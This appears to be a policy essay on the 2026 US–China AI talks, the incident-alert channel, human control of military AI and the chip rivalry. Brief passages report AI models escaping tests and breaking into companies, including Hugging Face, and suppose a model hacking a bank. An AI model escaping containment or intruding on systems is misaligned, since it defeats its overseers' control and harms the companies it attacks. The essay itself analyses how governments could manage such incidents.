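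The two governments announced the results of Xi's state visit (23–25 September) as it ended. They set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed both within a day, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and a government statement.

The two texts are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still says "AI". The governments were using different terms within a day, a small sign that they might also interpret the word "incident" differently.

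Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the US–China channel for AI incidents, or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent later said that either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

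According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue the exchanges (Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

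In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. This would be the first part of the dialogue to touch on how companies develop and release models, but he described it as an expectation, not an agreement.

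Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". He did not define "major". In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions.

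| Date in 2026 | What the two sides agreed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | To start a new round of talks on AI safety | The agenda |
| 25–26 September, Washington | A regular dialogue, another round in November and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count, who answers and what follows |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | What counts as a major action, and how either side would check |

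None of this slows or forbids developing any model. The military commitment limits how armed forces use AI, not what companies build or release. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

In early December it was still unclear whether the November round of the dialogue had taken place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but neither his remarks afterwards nor the official Chinese account describes a session. Trump and Xi were next expected to meet, for a fourth time, in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

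### Shared danger or a by-product of rivalry?

The talks may have happened because both governments felt exposed to the same danger, as the caution argument predicts. Or they may have been a by-product of rivalry, with each side wanting to learn about the other and keep a trade truce going.

The setting supports the second explanation. A treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for trade ran the talks alongside negotiations over tariffs and farm goods. Chinese officials wanted a "win-win" mood before Xi's visit, and the former American officials valued the talks partly as a source of intelligence. The two leaders planned to meet four times in a year, and an AI dialogue gave them something easy to announce.

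But the incident channel makes sense mainly as protection against a danger that both sides face. In July, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into an American company. If another American model escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese investigators could trace the attack to the United States and find that it was too sophisticated for most criminals. Without a warning, they might well conclude that the NSA did it. An early call from Washington could prevent retaliation, and Americans would want the same call if a Chinese model broke into one of their banks.

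This can work even if neither government trusts the other's intentions, as long as each believes the other wants to avoid a fight over an accident. There is a precedent in the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the nuclear test ban. Both countries went on building missiles.

Bessent's role is another hint that Mythos mattered. He warned the heads of American banks about the model in April and proposed the alert system to China in September. His concern about AI attacks on banks gave him good reason to raise incidents with the country most likely to build the next such model. But he would probably have led the talks anyway, because he already handled trade with China.

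The AI passages in the September statements don't mention any specific model or accident. By then, officials in both capitals had also heard about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and other misbehaviour, which were better suited to an incident channel than the hacking skill Mythos showed in April. Most likely, the trade truce gave the two governments a forum and a date, and the year's demonstrations and accidents gave them the subject. The 2024 Geneva meeting suggests that some talks might have happened without Mythos, but it produced no incident channel.

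The talks survived one mild test of whether they depend on good relations. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Three days later, Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI safety. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and upbeat talks, with the arguments over chips unresolved. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026), analysts said that the new restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could still strain the détente.

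### The lead, and what to do with it

Chris McGuire argued, in discussing domestic regulation, that America can hold back its models only while China is several months behind. His argument also bears on the talks. It implies that the United States would first protect its lead, above all by keeping advanced chips from China, and then give up some of it for safety.

Bessent's position in November was close to the first half of this. He said American laboratories needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. He did not say how large a lead would be enough, or what the United States would do with it.

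Trump's behaviour fits McGuire's argument less well. In May he cited the American lead as a reason to postpone his review order. In August, after Moonshot's release suggested a smaller gap, he said he didn't want restrictions that would make America "come in second to China". He objected to restraint both when the lead was comfortable and when it was shrinking, so his view probably doesn't depend on its size. McGuire may be right that a lead makes restraint feasible, but having one evidently doesn't make a government want restraint.

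Chinese state media recommended the opposite order, with cooperation first and fewer barriers. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a China Economic Net commentary published by 千龙网, argues that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation for everyone and that the two countries should give up zero-sum thinking. It recommends that they use the dialogue to assess safety risks together, agree on limits for AI's use and handle sudden dangers. It lists disinformation, loss of privacy, biased algorithms and malicious use among the risks, but doesn't mention Mythos or AI systems that find software flaws.

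The proposal would also help Chinese companies get American chips, just as McGuire's would help keep American companies ahead. The commentary doesn't explain why Washington should give up its advantage before China limits anything in return. There was some interest in narrower steps. During Xi's visit, the state newspaper China Daily published *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), and in October it covered a discussion at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

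Neither order deals well with the complaint from IDC's analysts. If Americans protect their lead by withholding tools that find software flaws, Chinese banks and hospitals stay exposed for longer, and Chinese officials have more reason to want a Mythos of their own. If Americans shared the flaws and their fixes but kept the model, they would reduce that pressure without giving up much of their lead. The NSA would lose some ways into Chinese networks, which is probably why sharing would be hard to agree on even inside the US government.

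The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December raise the same problem for the incident channel. They may threaten networks in both countries, but no model had escaped or attacked anyone. It is not publicly known whether such a discovery counts as an incident. If it does, Washington should tell Beijing which systems to replace first, which would help protect messages that American spies may want to read. If it doesn't, Chinese officials have to guess which systems those are.
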